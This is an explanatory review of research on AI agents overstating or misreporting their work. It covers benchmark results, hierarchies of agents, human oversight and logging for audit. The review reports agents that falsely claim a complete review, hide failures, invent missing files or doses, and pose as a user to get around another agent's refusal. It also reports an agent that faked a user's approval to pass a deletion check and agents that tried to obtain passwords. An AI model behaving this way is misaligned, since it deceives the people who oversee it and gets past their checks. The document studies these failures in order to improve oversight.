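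The researchers ran eight commercial models, each in its maker's own software, and four models with publicly available weights. Each model attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Every task would fit in the context window of every commercial model, and the largest would fill 76% of the smallest window. The researchers also asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

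Software then searched each run's record for text from every file. This lenient test counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context window, including as a search result. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified what the agent had said about its coverage.

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the gap.

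| What happened | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It left files out and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| It left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It left files out and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |

If an overseer set aside the 152 reports that admitted a gap, 988 would remain. Only 37% of those came from agents that had touched every file. Even that figure overstates how thoroughly the agents read, because about one in six of the agents that touched every file had read less than half of the lines.

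People could disagree about whether an agent misleads the reader by not mentioning a gap. A reviewer may reasonably search for likely problems instead of reading everything, and an agent that never claimed full coverage has not said anything false. But the agents had been asked about scope, so the reader would expect them to mention a gap. Counting only explicit false claims lowers the rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews from 80.4% to 52.8%.

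The choice also changes which model looks best. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest combined rate, 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, but all of those reviews made explicit false claims. Grok 4.6 made explicit false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. GPT-5.6-luna, one of three GPT-5.6 models in the test, had the highest combined rate, 96.2%.

### What the false claims concealed

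Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. They missed them mainly because they hadn't seen all the evidence, not because of the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context, but only 1.8% of the time when any of it was missing.

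Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. These reports were poor reviews, but they were still useful because the reader could see from them that more work was needed.

An agent may also open a file without really checking it. The researchers gave a model a single flawed proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form and reported that it had checked every line. It may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory, without comparing it with the written proof. If so, its claim to have checked every line was false, but it may not have known that.

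The rates in OverclaimBench are not reliable estimates for agents' work in general, because the benchmark has only five tasks. Smyth and colleagues also chose large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined most of the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

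### Does adding worker agents help?

A hierarchy should reduce the problem, since no agent has to review all 519 documents alone. Smyth and colleagues tested this with another 1,200 runs, using three Claude models and the three GPT-5.6 models. In half the runs, they told the main agent to give substantial parts of the review to worker agents and combine their findings. In the other half, they told it to do everything itself. The tasks and files were the same in both conditions, and the researchers counted a file as touched if the main agent or any worker had touched it.

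| Outcome | Workers forbidden | Workers required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Of these, falsely claimed to be complete | 207 | 98 |
| Of these, gap not mentioned | 69 | 85 |
| Of these, gap admitted | 66 | 12 |

The work clearly improved, and the number of misleading reports fell by a third, from 276 to 183. But the share of incomplete reviews whose reports concealed the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. With workers required, that share ranged from 83% for Claude Opus 5, which had only six incomplete reviews, to 100% for Claude Fable 5 and two of the GPT-5.6 models.

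The rise came from the Claude models. The GPT-5.6 models had concealed nearly all their gaps when working alone, so they could not get much worse.

One possible explanation is that the remaining gaps were smaller and easier to overlook. The averages imply that an incomplete review left out about 23% of the files when the agent worked alone and about 8% when it had workers. Another is that the main agent had no information about the gap. An agent working alone has its own file requests in its context window, whereas a manager has only its workers' reports. If a worker skips three files without reporting it, its manager may mistakenly claim full coverage.

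The published results do not separate these explanations. Checking whether the workers' reports mentioned the missing files would do so. If they did, the manager dropped the warning; otherwise, the information was lost before it reached the manager. The omissions by Claude models fit the second explanation slightly better. Working alone, these models always either claimed full coverage or disclosed the gap, but with workers they did not mention the gap in 18 reviews. This is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the manager had neither a report of a gap nor enough information to rule one out.

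Either way, if a manager doesn't mention any gaps, an overseer cannot assume there are none. Software could instead compare the assigned files with the files each worker opened, and attach a list of the differences to the final report.

### Tasks that an agent cannot finish

In OverclaimBench, agents could choose whether to finish the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents would admit failure when success was impossible. They wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, and blocked each in one of five ways. None of the instructions encouraged the agent to lie. The table shows how often agents gave no sign of the problem, across 11 models released in 2025 or earlier.

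| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answered without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | Gave a definite answer anyway | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is not | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
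| The agent has no tool for downloading a file | Did not mention the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Did not mention the failed download | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

Sometimes the agent created the missing file itself, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in 22.3% of tasks without a download tool and 45.0% of tasks where the file did not exist. These figures exclude cases where the agent's answer or the invented file contained any hint that the content was made up, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

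Such a file is especially dangerous in a hierarchy. A manager that checks the worker's report against it will find that the two agree, because the worker wrote both.

Many of the original tasks required an answer in a strict format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models that had done badly, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5–95.0% to 47.5–72.5%. Developers who want workers to fill in fixed fields may create the same problem. If a form allows only "low", "medium" or "high" for risk, an agent that could not read the file has to guess or break the format.

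Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped. The rate of hidden failures fell from 64–83% to 25–50%, depending on the model. Removing the follow-up task from the download instructions helped less. One model's rate fell from 90% to 70%, and another's barely changed. None of the changes made agents reliably honest. Removing hints about a file's contents, for example, had little effect on how often agents invented those contents.

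### False reports in everyday programming

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between programmers and coding agents, rather than tests with planted defects and broken tools. They compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and two or more in 100.

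In one case, a user complained that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit it reported, but the new code discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment, so it did not create the tables.

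To classify such errors, Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected.

| Type of false or unsupported claim | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | It counted 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
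| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | It presented a guess about why a program made no sound as the established cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | It reported that a new version was running well, when the test result described the old one |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. Agents rarely invented actions. Errors about whether or when the agent had acted, or what the action had changed, made up only 3.8% of the claims. More often, the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. In the "Done" example, the changes had passed 225 tests, so a manager who checked only the test results would have accepted the report.

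In the case of the silent program, the main agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that part of the program might not be receiving any sound. In its final report, the main agent stated as fact that this part carried no audio data. The hedge disappeared, as worker 11's "may" did in the contract example.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and check each one against the record. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were flagged correctly. The same model, given only the report and the record and asked to find unfaithful claims, caught 60%, with 79% flagged correctly. FaithDetector also had a list of error types to look for and a set procedure for going through the claims, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The researchers both designed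 the detector and made the judgments it was scored against, so the detector and those judgments may share blind spots.

The 37% figure comes from people who agreed to publish their sessions and worked on public projects, so it may not apply to private companies. It also includes errors other than false completion claims, such as mistaken explanations of bugs.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to do delegated work as expected. In 10.3% of these, the agent had misreported what it did, the fourth most common of 23 complaints. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that agents kept running without making progress.

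These percentages are shares of complaints and do not show how often agents fail. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, and the ranking differed from the one from Reddit. In the survey, the failures that people rated as most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice, and misreported work was among them. Because users can complain only about what they notice, the number of complaints may understate the problem.

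### Mistakes and deception

Guo and colleagues call the behavior they measured "agentic upward deception", but their definition does not mention intent. They score a task as 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and count a report as deceptive when

success judged from the report > success judged from the record

An agent meets this definition if it lies, but also if it loses track of what it did or believes a worker's false report.

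Some of their records suggest more than forgetfulness. In one task, an agent searched for a patient's dose of a blood thinner, and its own program printed "Dose found: None". The agent then chose a specific dose and wrote a plausible explanation for it, although the correct information had been in its context window moments before. This does not show what the model was trying to do. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat an error message as a minor glitch and fill the gap with whatever seems likely.

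Stronger evidence comes from an agent's reasoning before it acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an agent whose user told it to "post" a code review. The agent assigned the task to a worker agent, which refused to act without direct orders from the user. The main agent reasoned that a new worker might treat an opening message as the user's own instruction. It then started a new worker, posing as the user in the opening message and falsely saying that the user had written the review. A safety check blocked the attempt.

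In this case, the agent sent the false statement down the hierarchy, and its reasoning shows what the statement was for. Anthropic found such ways around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, and describes them as attempts to finish the user's task. They are therefore far rarer than the misleading reports in OverclaimBench, which an agent can make without planning to get around a restriction.

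### How training might produce false reports

Developers train agents by letting them attempt many tasks and giving each attempt a score, called a reward. Training makes behavior that earns high rewards more common. Smyth and colleagues discuss several ways this could teach a model to overstate its work, but did not test any of them.

The simplest explanation is that graders see only the final report and favor good news. Admitting a gap would then lower an agent's score, so training would punish honesty. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of o3, an older model that made false claims about its actions. OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training on human ratings made a model better at convincing people but not correspondingly more accurate.

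Anthropic found that at the start of Mythos 5.1's reward-based training, the model mentioned a grader in most of the longer coding tasks, even though its instructions had not. Anthropic does not think that this led to cheating in most cases, and the rate did not rise much during training. The finding shows that models consider how someone will score them, but not that this is why they misreport their work.

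A second explanation is that the reward does not identify which parts of an attempt were good. Training often gives one score to a whole run, which may include hundreds of actions. If an agent solves a difficult problem, skips a routine check and reports that it did the check, a high score reinforces all three, even if the grader can read the whole record. But a single score would favor false claims only if runs containing them tended to score well. Smyth and colleagues offer this as a plausible cause without direct evidence.

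False claims could also arise even when grading is accurate. Suppose every training task is short enough that the agent always finishes it. Every report of success is then true, so the agent earns the same reward whether it learns "finish the work, then report it" or "report that the work is finished". A model that learned the second rule would report truthfully until it met a task long enough to be worth skipping. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It would fit the finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. However, poor grading would produce the same pattern, because agents fail more often on hard tasks and so have more failures to hide.

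The remedy depends on the cause. If graders are the problem, developers should show them the record of the agent's work. If the training tasks were too easy, even a perfect grader would not help until the developer added tasks the agent cannot finish. To find out which cause matters more, a researcher could train copies of one model with and without each change and compare how often they misreport unfinished work.

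OpenAI has tried something close to the second remedy. According to Smyth and colleagues, it trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for reporting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always reported the failure when the file it was supposed to download did not exist, which they attribute to this kind of training. But it hid the failure in 62.5% of tasks with a broken file reader. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released later, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The effect of training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to tasks that are possible but long.

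### Are newer models more honest about their work?

Anthropic's own measurements show improvement. During training, an automated checker looks for final reports that contradict what the model did, and flags only clear-cut cases. On training tasks that several models shared, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, 0.18% by Mythos 5.1, and between 0.16% and 0.30% by other recent models. Anthropic also tests each model in about 4,100 simulated situations, where Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models. In the same system card, however, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to state things it knows are false when it thinks the falsehoods will do little harm.

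The change was much larger in another test, where models had to summarize a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reported these results in its summary of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. These evaluations probably measure different skills. When a test fails, an error message appears in the agent's context window, and the agent only has to report it. To notice that it never opened a file, the agent has to compare what it did with what it was asked to do. Models may have become much better at reporting failures they can see while remaining poor at noticing what they skipped.

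OverclaimBench gives little evidence that more capable models report more honestly. In the delegation experiment, the more capable models in each family were no more likely to disclose a gap they had left in a review. They can still produce fewer misleading reports in total if they finish more of their reviews.

Smyth and colleagues did not test Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model, so the benchmark cannot show whether the newest systems do better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models' communication clearer, but a clear report can still be false. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists turns that end before the work is done among the behaviors developers may see. An agent that stops early has unfinished work to disclose, though stopping early is not itself a false claim.

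Reports from users do not show a clear improvement. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of programmers' sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems users raised. That share could rise even if false reports became rarer, as long as other problems declined faster.

Simulated tests are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its simulated situations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behavior. If models report more honestly when they suspect a test, some of the improvement in the simulations would not carry over to ordinary work.

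## Do managers and people at the top notice?

A false or incomplete report does less damage if someone higher up spots the problem. In ordinary supervision, though, the reader has only the report, not the record or the source material. Careful reading can reveal some faults but not others.

### What a report can reveal by itself

A manager agent can notice when two workers' reports contradict each other. It can see that a worker left a required field empty or covered only 19 of its 20 assigned contracts. It can also question an implausible result, such as a current customer contract with an expiry date in 1925.

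Contradictions appear only where assignments overlap. In the example of the 500 contracts, each contract went to one worker, so no other worker could contradict worker 11 about contract 212. A developer could also give 50 of the contracts to a second worker. That would add 10% to the reading, but any particular contract would have only a 10% chance of being read twice, and the second worker might make the same mistake if it ran on the same model.

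A gap is harder to notice when the report is consistent, because the manager would have received the same words if the work had been complete. In the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, most reports on incomplete reviews gave no sign of the gap.

### Claims that managers pass on unchecked

A manager can also repeat a worker's claim without trying to check it. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a brief warning that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The warning is based on internal reports and preliminary measurements.

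The warning comes from another model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had asked it to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions, and Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to analyze such settings in future. Anthropic published no rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. They also know about it only secondhand, because Mythos 5 was summarizing what others had found.

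Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still describes its main automated behavior test's coverage of multi-agent scenarios as relatively thin. It also describes a rare case in which Fable 5.1 got past a check that required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. The check relied on the model's own word. Fable 5.1 quoted the user as approving the deletions, but the user had never written the quoted words. A manager that accepts a worker's description of its own work as proof can be misled in the same way.

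### When a manager can send work back

Many agent frameworks let a manager reject a worker's output and order a revision. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this power improves the result. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews.

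Two teams reported on each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. In one team, the manager could only comment on the latest piece of work. In the other, the manager read everything the team had produced and could order up to two revisions. A panel of five models scored the reports.

| Average per report | Manager could only comment | Manager could order revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.72 | 4.62 |
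| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens the team used | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The writer added the extra hedges when it revised. Its first drafts hedged about as much as the other team's reports. When it revised, it typically kept 88% of the previous draft, softened some claims and added qualifications. None of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite.

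In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, agents dropped hedges that the source contained. In Agachan and colleagues' study, criticism from a manager seems to have led agents to add hedges without new evidence. Either change makes a report harder to interpret, because an overseer cannot tell a "may" that reflects real doubt from one added to satisfy a manager. Agachan and colleagues only counted words, so they could not tell the difference either.

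They conclude that a manager with this power helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. The experiment did not test whether verification helps, because every listed specification was correct in 85 of the 86 reports, so the manager had almost no factual errors to catch. The harm was small. Two people who compared the reports on 20 of the laptops preferred the team without revisions in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to an even split.

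### When nobody checks the whole

A manager may also miss a problem because nobody on the team has looked for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

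The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how a team behaves on another task.

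To find out why, the researchers had another model read the records of the sepsis runs. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, even though a test by any one of the nine agents counted. They were also less likely to discover that patients would be harmed, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did. Instead, agents ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

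Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Once the researchers accounted for differences in testing, discovering and fixing, the gap shrank to 4 points. In the news task, these behaviors explained the gap less well, and the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers then tried to repair the teams. The table compares each change with an ordinary team on the sepsis task.

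| Change | Gain in share of cases caught, in points | Part of the gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| A written statement of safety goals | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder made safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and written goals | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, including other coders' files. The manager wrote the safety goals before dividing the work, and the goals seem to have made each coder more cautious without making anyone test more. Using both was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

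Other remedies did not reliably work. The researchers tried having the manager, the other coders or special reviewers approve each part, and then told those reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They also told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. In another test, they required coders to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. Most reporting hierarchies rely on this kind of reporting, but it probably failed here because a coder who never runs the finished program has no concern to report.

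Adding a safety lead worked largely because it made one agent responsible for examining the product itself. In another test, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of managers raised the group's ethics score above a single agent's.

These experiments used only Claude models. Catching more sepsis cases also meant treating more people and spending more, so the remedies moved the teams' choice closer to a single agent's but did not enable them to meet both targets.

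An older study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), gave poor supervision a smaller role. It sorted failures into three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. According to Agachan and colleagues, it traced most breakdowns to the specifications agents received and to misalignment between agents, rather than to too little supervision. Those proportions describe systems from 2025 or earlier. They also show where failures began, not who could have stopped them. If a manager forgets to mention annexes in an assignment and the worker skips one, the specification is at fault, but someone who compared the files with the finished work could still notice the omission.

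### Merging reports of unknown reliability

When workers disagree, a manager needs to know how far to trust each of them. Suppose four workers check the same contract, which is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone reads it. Three report that it is safe, and one reports that it is dangerous. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent and that each worker is as reliable on safe contracts as on dangerous ones. A report from a worker that is right with probability p then multiplies the odds of whatever it reported by p/(1 − p).

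If all four are right 75% of the time, each report changes the odds by a factor of 3. The three reports of "safe" multiply the odds of safety by 27 and the report of "dangerous" divides them by 3, leaving odds of 9 to 1 that the contract is safe. The table shows how these odds change with the workers' reliability.

| How reliable the workers are | Chance that the contract is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
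| All four are right 75% of the time | 10% |
| The three are right 60% of the time, the one 95% | 85% |
| The three are right 95% of the time, the one 60% | 0.02% |
| All four are right 75% of the time, but the three copied one source | 50% |

The manager receives the same four reports in every row. If it follows the majority, it will be badly wrong in the second case. The workers' stated confidence would help only if it matched how often they were right, but agents' reports tend to drift toward the same moderately confident tone.

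*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train manager agents, suggests a "Bayesian combiner", which would weigh reports much as the calculation above does. None of the 84 works it selected, up to May 4, 2026, contains one, though the survey may have missed some methods.

The survey also found only one method, C3, that estimates how much a particular message changed the outcome. Without such an estimate, training may give no more reward to a worker whose warning saved the project than to one that sent routine updates. The survey found no method that trains a manager to decide when to stop. The systems stop when an outside check confirms the answer or when they reach a fixed number of steps, so their managers get no direct training in judging whether they have enough information to write a report.

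### Limits of the person at the top

A human overseer has much less time to read than a manager agent. At 250 words a minute and about three-quarters of a word per token, a person would need about 250 hours to read the 500 contracts. The top agent's 1,000-token report takes three minutes to read, while checking even one contract takes half an hour.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent design makes oversight worse over time. Agents produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can review them, and they keep asking for approval until people stop paying close attention. Fluent writing and citations can make a text seem accurate. Developers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

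Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A lawyer who no longer reads contracts may gradually lose the ability to spot a strange clause. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, because developers train models on human feedback, and people who oversee agents poorly may give feedback that reinforces the problem. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and interfaces that help people regain their understanding of the task, and they want employers to rotate overseers and help them keep their skills.

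This position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, from chatbots and from users' own accounts. It makes a strong case that having a person approve the work doesn't guarantee effective oversight. It gives less direct evidence about how quickly someone overseeing a hierarchy of agents would lose skill, or whether the proposed remedies would prevent that.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the argument with an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they made only generic checks, didn't gather evidence that could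 expose the defect, or misread the evidence they had.

In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people decided how closely to check the AI's work based on the stakes, the time available and how well the AI had done before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

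The people in the experiment could inspect the code, but an overseer at the top of a hierarchy may have only a report. A missing annex is like a hidden defect, because nothing in the report looks wrong. If software marked the annex as unread, the omission would become a visible failure, which people in the experiment were good at noticing. But such warnings would have to be rare enough that overseers don't start dismissing them as they do approval requests.

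### The case for relying on summaries

The opposing view is that a good summary lets a person oversee work they could never read in full. In 15 minutes, an overseer could read half of one contract, or read a report on all 500 contracts and spend the remaining time on anything suspicious. Even a flawed summary may be far better than reading a tiny sample. People who run large organizations already depend on summaries for this reason.

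In Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 5's training, for example, another Claude model summarized about 1.5 million training attempts and then summarized the summaries, looking for recurring and rare behavior. Staff read these summaries alongside underlying transcripts. Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, or roughly one in 3,750, and a person examined noteworthy claims directly.

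The review found that Opus 5 often gave confident answers its own reasoning did not support. In one case, the model guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and told the user it had compared the diagonals on a folded cube. No person could have read enough of the 1.5 million attempts to find such patterns unaided. But Anthropic did not report planting any problems to test the summaries, so the review does not show how many problems they miss.

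Common problems are also much easier to find this way. Suppose each example of a behavior has an independent 1% chance of reaching the final summary. A behavior that occurs in 1% of 1.5 million attempts has 15,000 examples, so it is almost certain to appear. One that occurs 69 times has an even chance of appearing. One that occurs once will almost certainly be missed, which is a problem for an overseer worried about a single dangerous contract. Even a common behavior can be missed if every summarizer considers it unimportant, because the chances are then not independent.

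A summary may also mention a problem without showing when or how often it occurs. The Opus 5 review listed "some instances" of the model working around restrictions to reach tools, credentials or information it was not supposed to have. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found through manual review that some computer tasks rewarded guessing passwords. It then tested its models on tasks that began at a login screen but provided no password, and every production model it tested tried to get credentials every time. The two reviews covered different training runs, so they don't directly compare the methods, but the login tests show that a closer look can reveal when and how often a problem occurs.

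A direct test would give three groups of overseers the same work and the same amount of time. The work would include some facts that should change their decision and some gaps in what the agents read. One group would receive only the final report, the second would receive the report and could also open the contracts and records, and the third would receive only the contracts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they need and whether they repair the damage. The test should also count false alarms, since an overseer who rejects everything would detect every problem.

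If the first group's decisions were about as good as the second group's, that would support relying on summaries alone. If the second group did much better, summaries would still be useful, but mainly as a guide to where to look. The third group would show how much a summary helps people compared with reading what they can for themselves.

The argument about lost skill would need a longer test. Researchers could follow overseers for several months and occasionally give them faulty reports and unsummarized contracts. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the overseers would catch fewer faults over time and get worse at judging contracts by themselves. If their performance held steady while they oversaw far more work than they could read, the case for summaries would be much stronger.

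## What must be recorded so that a report can be checked

An overseer who doubts a report needs evidence that did not pass through the reporting chain. If the only evidence about contract 212 is what the agents wrote to each other, the overseer can check whether each manager summarized its workers' reports fairly, but not whether worker 11 read the annex.

That evidence should also come from something other than the agent under review, because the agent might invent a file to match its report, as some agents did in tests by Guo and colleagues. A log that the surrounding software writes automatically is better evidence, because the agent does not choose what goes into it.

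### What to keep at each level

The table lists what the software would need to keep in the contract example.

| What to keep | In the contract example | What an auditor could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assignment | The manager's instructions to worker 11 | Whether the manager asked about annexes |
| The material opened | Which contracts and annexes the worker opened, how much of each, and in which version | What no agent read |
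| Tool results | The error message from the annex | Whether the worker could have known about the gap |
| The report as sent | Worker 11's exact words, including "may" | What the worker disclosed |
| The reports received | The five reports as they appeared in the manager's context window | What the manager could have known |
| Links from claims to sources | From "minor termination risk" to worker 11's report, and from there to clause 14 | Where the word "minor" came from |

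Some systems shorten a report between sending and receipt, as the supervisor in Lin and colleagues' system does, so the software should keep both the version sent and the version received. An auditor who finds the annex in worker 11's report and in the manager's context window, but not in the manager's own report, knows that the manager dropped it.

Most of these items are easy to log. The links between claims and evidence are harder, because someone or something has to decide which evidence a claim is based on.

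### From a claim back to its evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that builds these links from the record of a coding agent's session. It turns the record into a graph, a network of items joined by labeled links, in five steps:

1. Small programs called hooks log events as they happen, such as a user's message or the start and end of a tool call. The system also keeps an unchanged copy of the full transcript, since hooks can miss events.
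2. Ordinary software sorts the transcript into separate entries for messages, tool calls, results and so on. Each entry points back to its place in the original, and the software marks anything missing or unfamiliar instead of dropping it.
3. A language model groups the entries into units of work, such as one command and its output. Files, tables and plots become items of their own.
4. The model groups those units into phases, such as inspecting data, doing the work, checking it, or stating a conclusion.
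5. The model adds the links. There are six types, with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

A reviewer starts at a conclusion and follows the "supports" links to a table or test result, then follows further links to the command that produced it and to any later checks. The reviewer can open the original entry at each step.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate this on two sessions. In the first, an agent analyzed hourly measurements of air pollution. Its first script crashed because optional software was missing, and the graph connected the crash to the repair, the successful rerun and the final plot. In the second, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analyzing networks. The agent checked how the function should handle missing points in the network only after it had passed its tests, and this check led the agent to correct the function and test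 it again. The agent's final message mentioned one passing test run, but a reviewer could see from the graph which test covered which behavior.

These are demonstrations, and nobody measured whether reviewers find more errors, or find them faster, with the graph than with the plain transcript. The first two steps follow fixed rules, but the later ones depend on a model's judgment and can be incomplete or wrong. The same session might also produce a different graph the second time, and the researchers recommend testing for this. They describe the graph as an aid to review, so they keep the original entries available.

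An auditor can find unsupported claims by following links backward from each claim, but this method works poorly for omissions. In the contract example, no path leads from "no major issues" to the unopened annex, because no claim depends on the annex. To find omissions, the auditor has to start with the assigned material and the failed tool calls and look for items that no report mentions. The same record can support both checks, but the auditor needs a list of these unmentioned items as well as a list of claims.

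### What current systems record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and what their claims rest on. It distinguishes links that are logged, inferred or declared by the agent. Software can log directly that worker 11 opened contract 212. A person or a model has to infer that clause 14 supports the phrase "termination risk". If worker 11 cites clause 14 as its source, that link is declared. The survey treats declared links as the weakest kind. An agent can cite a passage it did not use, or one that does not support the claim.

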